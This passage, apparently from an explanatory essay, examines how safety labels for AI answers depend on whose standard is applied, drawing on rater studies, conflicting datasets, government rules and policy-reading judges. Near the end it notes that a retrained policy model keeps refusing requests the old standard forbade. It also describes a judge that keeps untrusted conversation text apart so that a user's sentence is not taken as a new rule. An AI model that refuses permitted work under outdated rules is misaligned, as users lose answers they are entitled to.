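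Cultural zone explained about 5% of the variation in strictness on average, and so did age, gender and ethnicity together. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone improved predictions even after the researchers had allowed for demographics. The effect is therefore real, but it explains little of the variation, so a developer can't learn what "Indian raters" or "women" think of an answer by asking two or three of them.

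The same paper estimates that raters who don't represent the relevant cultures would wrongly pass roughly 10% of items, which people from some of those cultures would judge unsafe. This is compatible with the 5%, because background may make almost no difference to most items and a large difference to a few, which would keep the average over all items small. The practical difficulty for a labelling project is knowing in advance which items are strongly affected.

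### When datasets contradict each other

Rater studies hold the rules fixed and vary the people. Public safety datasets also differ in their rules, and a judge that fits one can do badly on another. The Qwen Team found this when it tested judges on Aegis, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, and on OpenAI's moderation data. Both consist of prompts. These are F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*:

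| Judge | Aegis | OpenAI moderation data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, "controversial" counted as safe | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard fits Aegis well but is too strict for OpenAI's data, where it flags many prompts labelled safe. The last two rows are more informative because they come from one judge, whose ability is the same in both. Moving the middle class across the line between safe and unsafe lowers the judge's score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by about 12 on OpenAI's data.

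The conflicts were more pronounced for prompts than for answers. The Qwen Team's explanation is that some developers let a doubtful prompt through and trust the model to answer it well, while others block it. That choice matters less when judging an answer, but some conflicts remain.

The widest gap was on the answers in the Qwen Team's in-house Chinese dataset on politically sensitive topics. It has 4,038 answers, exactly half of them labelled harmful. In strict mode, which counts controversial answers as unsafe, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 90.4 and WildGuard scored 17.7. A judge that flagged every answer in this dataset would score 67. WildGuard's score means that it caught only about a tenth of the answers labelled harmful.

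WildGuard and the other companies' judges probably did badly on the political set because they had learned a different standard. The best of the other companies' judges reached 46.5. Weakness in Chinese explains little of WildGuard's result, since it scored between 69.8 and 83.2 on three other sets of answers translated into Chinese. The Qwen Team's policy covers false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that is "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public. AILuminate, for comparison, has no category for political falsehood, apart from advice on elections and false claims that damage a living person's reputation.

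F1 measures how well a judge's verdicts match the labels in the test set. Qwen3Guard's score of 90.4 therefore shows that it agrees with the people who labelled this set. That isn't surprising, since the same team wrote the policy, prepared the training labels and built the test. The score doesn't show that the labellers were right about any government action or historical event. If people with other views relabelled these 4,038 answers, the same judges could rank in a different order.

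In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), Ashraf, Wang and colleagues collected 5,799 questions in Arabic, 3,073 of them about sensitive matters in the Arab world, and put them to five models. For controversial topics such as elections and repression, they wrote two sets of criteria, one from a government's viewpoint and one from its opponents'.

In one case, the model Jais was asked whether the Lebanese government ignores corruption in state institutions for personal gain. It answered that this was untrue and that the government was taking action. This answer passed the government's criteria and failed the opposition's. When the question was reworded to ask for examples of such corruption, Jais supplied some, and both verdicts reversed. Neither answer could have passed both tests, because the opposition's criteria require an answer to confirm the claim and the government's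 require it not to.

Across all the regional questions, 54.9% of GPT-4o's answers were harmful by the government's criteria and 33.5% by the opposition's. The other four models showed a gap in the same direction. These figures are rough because GPT-4o itself did the judging, and the researchers compared its verdicts with a person's only on general risks, where about 55% of the Arabic answers it flagged were truly harmful. The models are also old by now. But the main point doesn't depend on the exact percentages. If two standards differ on at least 21% of answers, a judge that gives one verdict per answer must contradict one of them on each of those answers, so even with better training its average agreement with the two can't exceed about 89%.

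Some low scores come from a bad judge rather than a clash of standards. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 1,440 answers from Arabic language models under the MLCommons hazard categories, with a third person to settle disagreements. Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, a judge for 17 languages, use the same categories, but Llama Guard 4 agreed with the experts on only 65.3% of answers and PolyGuard on 59.0%. A judge that called every answer safe would have scored 57.6%. PolyGuard caught 6.7% of the unsafe answers. Qwen3Guard, which has its own categories, agreed with the experts on 84.7% of answers in strict mode.

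So two developers can adopt the same list of hazards and get judges that apply it very differently. PolyGuard's errors were large enough to reverse a safety ranking of three models. ALLaM 2 ranked safest and Karnak 1 least safe by Qwen3Guard's verdicts, but PolyGuard's verdicts ranked Karnak 1 safest and ALLaM 2 least safe.

A majority vote of the three judges agreed with the experts on 67.8% of answers, far below Qwen3Guard alone, because the two judges that missed most of the answers the experts considered unsafe could outvote the one that caught them.

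### Standards set by governments

In China, the state has written part of the standard. In February 2024, the committee for national cybersecurity standards published TC260-003, a technical document for companies that offer generative AI to the public. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting the overthrow of the state and damaging the national image, but also terrorism, violence and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specific services.

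The document also specifies how to test a model. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. On samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

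The last requirement addresses the weakness of AILuminate, which gives the top grade to a model that refuses everything. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so to pass, a provider's model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way instead of refusing.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It still uses listed risks and question banks. The T means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because public services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

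*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, uses CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test with the same five groups and the same number of categories. In multiple-choice questions on violations of values, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B picked the right answer 93.2% of the time, level with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. When asked risky questions about values directly, Llama declined 72.2% of them and Qwen 88.4%. Llama could evidently recognise what the test counted as a violation, but it had less training than Qwen to act on it.

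Zhang and colleagues then trained DeepSeek's R1 models on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples and released the new versions for anyone to use. On questions that called for a refusal, these versions refused more often and gave harmful answers slightly less often. The training also aimed at "positive guidance", meaning replies that both decline and steer the user towards approved values. A developer elsewhere who downloads one of these models for its better safety scores also gets a model trained to promote those values.

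The United States has instead used government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, a model must not favour "ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance relies mainly on documents from the seller, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model.

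The order covers only what the government buys, and it contains no question bank or pass rate. An annotator applying it would have to decide what counts as a dogma, and the order's own example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters think treating this as a dogma corrects a slant that developers had introduced, while critics think it creates a slant in the other direction. Both groups could accept the word "neutral" and still label the same answer differently.

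Someone still has to turn each government's text into labels to make a dataset. But official rules have known authors, which is an advantage over most public datasets. In the Qwen Team's political test set, by contrast, the policy is a short paragraph and the labels are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the standard comes from the law, the company or individual annotators.

### The Delphi dispute

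The sharpest argument over labels of this kind began with Delphi, a model with no safety purpose that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. Delphi took a short description of an action and returned a moral verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The researchers had trained it on about 1.7 million judgements, drawn largely from crowdworkers in the United States. In the first version of the paper, human evaluators agreed with around 92% of its verdicts.

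Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the whole project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). A survey can report that most crowdworkers think an action is wrong, which is a fact about crowdworkers. A model that outputs "it's wrong" leaves out whose opinion that is, so its output is a moral claim. The model can't justify that claim, because it has no reasons beyond the pattern of earlier judgements. On this view, the 92% measures how well Delphi predicts opinion, and a higher figure wouldn't give it any more moral authority.

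Delphi's makers replied that they had meant to describe people's moral judgements, not to give advice, and they added warnings to the public demonstration. They also accepted that Delphi's judgements leaned towards American views. Their reply is fair about their intentions, but a user who typed in a question got a verdict with no indication of how many people had disagreed with it.

Acceptability labels, like Delphi's training data, reduce the opinions of particular people to a word. The resemblance is weaker if the label names its standard. "Fails rule 6 of this company's policy" is a factual statement that someone can check, and it leaves open whether rule 6 is a good rule, just as a café can ban phone calls without claiming that they are immoral. The criticism applies fully only to a dataset that labels answers "unsafe" without naming a standard, so that readers may assume any sensible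 person would agree.

Many datasets make it hard to find out whose judgement their labels carry, and reuse makes it harder, because the people who copy the labels are further from the original decisions. For example, about half of Ashraf and colleagues' Arabic questions came from an English safety dataset that other researchers had extended into Chinese. A translator put the Chinese questions back into English, and another put them into Arabic, replacing Chinese names and events with Arab ones. Abdelnasser and colleagues later merged the harmful questions into SalamahBench.

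That last step also shows that people can check a dataset's judgements when they reuse it. People reviewed the merged questions and checked their categories against the MLCommons hazard scheme. They listed the politically sensitive categories among the original dataset's limitations because the scheme didn't include them as hazards, and noted that some of the dataset's questions aren't harmful in every culture. This was careful work, but it also replaced one group's idea of harm with another's. The critics are right that standards spread through reuse, although the evidence here is about prompts and judges, and none of these studies traces a value from a labelled answer to a change in what users believe.

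### The case for a single standard

Defenders of a single standard can accept much of this and still doubt that there is a better alternative. A chatbot has to give some answer, and if annotators each follow their own convictions, users will get answers that reflect whichever convictions the training happened to reinforce. A written rule at least helps annotators judge similar answers alike.

There is decent evidence that detailed rules can produce consistency, at least when models apply them. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models from different companies read the same written definitions and judged whether users in 392 conversations had harmful intent. On nonviolent crime, the models were not unanimous in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for three human annotators. On hate speech and harassment, the models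 were only slightly more consistent than the humans. Some of the human errors had little to do with values. For example, annotators marked a conversation as financial harm but not as nonviolent crime, although both applied.

This supports the claim that a clear standard reduces accidental disagreement, but it doesn't rule out a shared misreading. It also doesn't show whether the definitions were good, since both of the Arabic viewpoints could have had perfectly consistent judges.

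The argument from legal duty is strong within one country. A company that offers a chatbot in China has to meet Chinese requirements whatever its annotators think, and a company that sells to US agencies has to satisfy its contract. But duties differ between countries, so the same account of a historical event could break a rule against damaging the national image in one and be required by a rule about historical accuracy in another. The law therefore justifies a fixed standard for each place where a company operates, but not a single standard for every user.

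Written rules also make labelling more accountable, but only if they are published. A user who thinks an answer was wrongly blocked can quote a published rule and argue about it, but has nobody to argue with if the label came from a majority vote of anonymous crowdworkers. A single unpublished standard is no easier to challenge than several. Disclosure has been poor. Only eight datasets in the search by Saakyan and colleagues met its requirements for describing raters, and even the carefully designed image study had no information about the backgrounds of the policy-trained raters whose labels it inherited.

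The remaining argument is that people everywhere agree about the worst harms and disagree only about borderline cases. The evidence partly supports this. Of the images that the diverse raters in the image study found harmful, the trained raters and one of the two automated judges missed fewer of the explicit and violent ones than of those involving bias. The estimate of 10% for culturally sensitive items also implies that about nine items in ten would keep their label.

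Still, the South Asian raters flagged several violent and explicit images that other people passed. In one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, roughly 1,400 people in eight countries rated the severity of 66 kinds of harmful content. Cultural zone helped to predict those ratings too. This doesn't refute the defenders, because people can disagree about how bad something is while all finding it unacceptable. But it means that a severity scale written in one country may draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in a different place from one written in another.

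The agreement on grave harms is a good reason to have one rule against helping someone build a weapon. It does not support a single rule for answering whether a government tolerates corruption, where one side requires the answer that the other forbids.

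## Training with more than one standard

A judge with two labels and one standard can't satisfy two groups that need opposite labels for the same answer. Developers have tried several remedies, and the easiest is to add a third label.

### A third label

At first, few of the Qwen Team's examples had the third label, "controversial", so the team also gave that label to examples on which its strict and lenient judges disagreed. This took four training runs and little extra human work.

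Changing the mix of training examples shifts a judge's verdicts on borderline answers. Suppose a judge trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives an answer a 60% chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the safe examples should halve the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the judge passes the answer. Doubling the unsafe examples instead should double the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, so the judge flags it. Judges trained on these two mixes would give different verdicts on every answer that the balanced judge puts between 33% and 67%.

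The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* probably swaps the names of its judges, since it notes that extra safe examples make a model more permissive but then gives them to the *strict* judge. The swap wouldn't change which items were labelled controversial, because that depends only on whether the judges disagree. The label therefore marks text near a classifier's boundary, which includes badly written or mislabelled examples as well as ones that people dispute.

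The team compared two labels with three on its four-billion-parameter judge, before the final round of relabelling. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| HarmBench answers | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
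| Aegis2.0 answers | 86.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Output of reasoning models | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |

The gains on prompts come entirely from picking the better mode for each test after seeing the scores. With modes picked this way, the three-label judge averages 89.4 over the seven prompt sets, against 85.8 for the two-label judge. It averages 85.6 if kept in strict mode throughout and 85.1 in loose mode. On the seven sets of answers, the three-label judge in strict mode throughout does slightly better than the two-label judge, 83.1 to 82.2. A developer that knows its standard can fairly choose a mode, but it should do so using a separate reference set. The comparison also leaves out a two-label judge with an adjustable cutoff, which might have done as well.

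A third label can only make a judge stricter or more lenient, but the government's and the opposition's criteria for Arabic answers each fail an answer that the other passes. If the judge marked both answers controversial, strict mode would block both and loose mode would allow both, so neither mode would apply either standard.

### Keeping the raters apart

A developer can also keep the disagreement that a majority vote discards by training a judge on every rater's label. If 38 of 100 raters rejected an answer, the judge would ideally give it a 62% chance of being acceptable. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) objected that such a figure shows how many people disagree but not who they are. An answer that 38% of every group rejects could get the same 62% as one that four-fifths of a minority group rejects.

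Their system learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new text, much as a film site predicts what each viewer will like. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who match that makeup, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for many such juries and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

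If the smaller group in the 100-rater example has a share $s$ of the seats, the expected share of objections is

$$0.2(1-s) + 0.8s = 0.2 + 0.6s$$

The jury therefore tends to reject the answer once the smaller group has more than half the seats. Jury learning leaves the choice of $s$ to the developer, who has to make it openly instead of letting it depend on who signed up to label.

Gordon and colleagues had 18 online community moderators choose juries to judge toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members implied by the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everyone. People, not chatbots, wrote these comments, but the method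 needs only text and raters. The 2025 work on demographic-aware experts that reported low agreement in DICES continues this line of research.

Jury learning needs data that most projects don't keep. The dataset has to record who gave each label, and each rater has to label enough texts for a model to predict their other labels. Storing people's ethnicity or politics next to their opinions also creates a privacy risk. The jury's votes are also only predictions. If a dataset has three raters from some group, a developer can give that group half the seats, but the votes in those seats will still be predictions of how those three people would label the text.

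### Judges that read the standard

The methods described so far require new labels for each new rule. A policy-reading judge avoids this by taking the written standard as part of its input. It should reverse its verdict on the shed instructions as soon as the developer replaces the strict standard with the permissive one.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such judges that anyone can download. Each takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI had developed the method for an internal judge called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This training still relies on labels, but they teach the judge how to apply a policy rather than one particular standard. Reading a policy for every text takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts need it. In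 some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the company's total computation.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each judge applied several policies to a text and scored only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored on 46.3% of texts, the smaller on 43.6% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. These figures are low partly because one mistake fails the whole text. With five policies and independent mistakes, for example, a judge that was 86% accurate on each policy would score on only about 47% of texts. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat these judges.

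The harder question is how well such judges handle unfamiliar policies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third restates everything in invented concepts, so that a judge can't fall back on what it already believes about safety. A judge has to name every violated rule and no others. These are the percentages of cases that judges got exactly right:

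| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Part of the decline comes from the policies getting longer, from 16 rules on average to 29 and then 33. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5's results would imply 96% accuracy per rule in the first two columns and 94% in the last. On the same assumption, gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy per rule falls from 94% to 87% and then 83%. In the last column, a judge that found no violations would be right about 79% of rules.

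Giving gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, along with the relevant exceptions, restored most of its accuracy on the second kind of policy, but required about 29 calls to the judge per conversation. OpenAI's rule-based rewards rely on the same idea. The test's labels are a weak point because they came from votes among frontier models, including earlier versions of the two models at the top of the table. Zhang, He and colleagues also found that judges relied on surface cues, for example by treating a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed.

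A judge can also give the right verdict without using the policy. In *LPG* (2026), researchers took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked judges for a new verdict, which should change from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a judge built to follow custom policies, switched in only 36%. It had apparently learned what violations usually look like and kept flagging conversations that looked like them.

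To counter this, *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on records of an AI agent's actions, pairing the same record with policies that allow the actions and policies that forbid them. The four-billion-parameter judge was right on 89.3% of AdaGuard's own test and 71.8% of DynaBench, the test released with DynaGuard. DynaGuard-8B did better on DynaBench, scoring 80.1% there and 64.1% on the AdaGuard test. *UniGuard* (2026) similarly found that adding policies to a judge's training raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with policies from the same domain, but barely changed it on two others.

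A single judge's accuracy varies a lot between policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists F1 scores from 0.72 for a game scenario to 1.00 for a language-learning one. Letting the judge reason raised the game score to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small judge that takes its criteria as questions and reports an F1 of 0.913 on a detailed list of categories. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral and other safety judges on posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own policy. The policy-adaptive judges caught most violations but flagged too many harmless posts.

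A developer who writes a new policy therefore still needs a reference set for it, though a few hundred labels may be enough, whereas a trained classifier needs many thousands. The set should include items whose label changes between the old policy and the new one. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses such items to score image judges. It counts a pair as correct only if the judge labels the same image correctly under both policies, so a judge that ignores the policy scores zero.

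### Widening who writes the standard

With judges that read a written policy, developers can easily change the standard, but they still have to decide who writes it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how members of the public helped write one. Participants used Polis, an online platform for deliberation, and the researchers turned the results into a constitution. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on it with the method that Bai and colleagues had used for Anthropic's own principles. This process expressed the public's views as written rules that anyone can read, rather than as thousands of separate labels.

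OpenAI consulted people about an existing standard, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Three of the four answers were written to cover different realistic opinions. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

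The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured popular answers regardless of what the Model Spec required. An average can also hide a group that mostly disagrees, as the majority label did for the 100 raters.

Researchers and a reasoning model both turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. The researchers inferred from one conversation that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, weighing risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI consulted the participants, but it chose the prompts, decided which changes to make and didn't take the final wording back to them. The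 immediate result was a revised document rather than a retrained model.

People can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, collecting more labels won't reveal this difference in preferences.

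The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population. They scored the answers people chose on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. People's choices spread widely on both scales, but the 21 language models tested clustered at the secular, self-expressive end when answering in English. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

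Sampling at a higher temperature didn't reliably produce answers with more varied values, but a plain instruction did. When the researchers asked one model for "four responses that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. They then tried to steer models towards each kind of value with four methods, including DPO. All four worked poorly with ordinary samples, even samples from 21 models, and substantially better with the varied ones.

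Community Alignment is a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons between varied answers, made by people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, enough to show where they disagree. Because the judgements are comparisons, they don't show which answers people find unacceptable. A project that collects acceptability labels could still use the same method of sampling varied answers at almost no cost.

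### Merging labels that conflict

Better data shows who disagrees, but the developer still has to choose what to train on. In the 100-rater example, 20% of the larger group of 70 and 80% of the smaller group of 30 object to the answer, here called answer A, for a total of 38 people. Suppose the model could also write a blander answer B, which 30% of each group objects to. The scores below are the shares of raters who accept an answer.

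| Merging rule | Answer A | Answer B | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | acceptable | acceptable | neither |
| Soft label | 0.62 | 0.70 | B |
| Worst-group rule | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |
| Separate policies | 0.80 or 0.20, by group | 0.70 for both | A for the larger group, B for the smaller |

A developer can train the judge on a *soft label*, which is the share of all raters who accept an answer. If the judge's score is the reward, the policy model learns to give B. The smaller group gains a lot, while objections in the larger group rise from 20% to 30%. If the developer instead uses the score to filter answers, with a cutoff of 0.5, both answers pass and the smaller group gains nothing. The protection also depends on the smaller group's size, because A would have the higher soft label if that group made up less than a sixth of raters.

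A *worst-group rule* scores an answer by its acceptance in the group that likes it least:

$$\text{score}(y) = \min_g a_g(y)$$

where $a_g(y)$ is the share of group $g$ that accepts answer $y$. Now the smaller group is protected whatever its size. If no answer like B exists, though, the model has to refuse, and the 56 people in the larger group who would have accepted A get nothing.

The rule is also sensitive to noise. Suppose ten groups have five raters each, and every rater has a 20% chance of objecting to some harmless answer. There is then a 45% chance that a majority of at least one group will object. Every direct answer also fails when one side requires what the other forbids, as with the question about Lebanese corruption.

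*Separate policies* give each group its own standard. If the larger group gets A and the smaller gets B, 23 people object, compared with 38 if everyone gets A and 30 if everyone gets B. The six members of the smaller group who had no objection to A still lose out, because they no longer see it. Assigning people a standard by their background would be a mistake, since background explained only about 5% of the differences in how strict raters were, and it would be better to let people choose their own.

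Separate policies also take the most work to train and check. A developer can instead put the standard in the prompt and reward each answer under that standard, or train a separate add-on to the model for each standard. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained add-ons for four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness, and merged them into one. This took 15–19% more processor time than ordinary DPO and raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 42.3 to 49.0. Merging made sense because most people want all four qualities at once. But merging two contradictory standards would produce a compromise that neither group chose, so a developer would have to keep those add-ons separate and load the right one for each user.

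### What stays fixed and who chooses

None of these merging rules accounts for people who are harmed by an answer but never see it. Every rater in a user's group might accept an answer that helps the user make a weapon, but the victims wouldn't be among those raters. One rough approach is to keep the rules the same for everyone on topics that involve harm to others, such as weapons, fraud and the sexual abuse of children, and to let them vary on tone, religion and adult themes, which mainly affect the person who chose the setting. The division isn't clean, because political persuasion or false health advice may begin with one willing reader and spread. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in practice, as it is less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec.

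Someone must have the right to choose the standard for everything the fixed rules don't cover. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer always has that right. This suits a gaming forum with its own rule about cheating, but it gives the forum's users no say, and a censor could use the same model just as easily. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several default standards that reflect different values. Users could then choose among published options but couldn't remove the fixed rules.

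The judge has to take the policy only from whoever chooses it. Feng and colleagues put the policy in the judge's trusted instructions and the conversation in a separate, untrusted part of the input, where the judge treats any instruction as evidence rather than following it. Otherwise, the judge could mistake a user's sentence for a new rule.

### When the standard changes

Any standard that people can influence will change over time, and OpenAI calls the Model Spec an evolving document in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. When the standard changes, some labels made under the old version become wrong, and scores from different years are no longer comparable. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that OpenAI's models followed the standard much better than its best system had the previous May. OpenAI attributed most of the difference to better training but acknowledged that some might come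 from changes to the policy.

When both the model and the standard change, a developer can separate their effects on the test score by applying the new standard to the old model's stored answers. Suppose the old model passed 80% of a test under the old standard and the new model passes 88% under the new one. If 85% of the old answers pass the new standard, five of the eight points came from the change in standard.

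Training with more than one standard is only possible if the developer records, for each label, which version of the standard was used, the individual raters' marks, and their answers to any yes-or-no questions. When a rule changes, the developer can run a policy-reading judge on the old items under both versions and send people the items whose verdicts differ. People should also check a random sample of the rest, because a judge like DynaGuard may not change its verdict when a rule is removed.

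*CaseLaw* (2026) describes a system that keeps a library of labelled cases and judges a new post by a vote among the most similar ones. People can change the standard by relabelling cases, without retraining a model or editing a prompt. In the system's best category on one set of posts, precision was 86.8% and recall 90.1%. But a new rule has no effect until the library contains cases that resemble what it forbids.

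All of these methods update the judge, but not the policy model already trained on its verdicts. When the standard becomes more permissive, that model will go on refusing what the old standard forbade, and a filter can't turn a refusal into an answer, so the developer has to train the policy model again.
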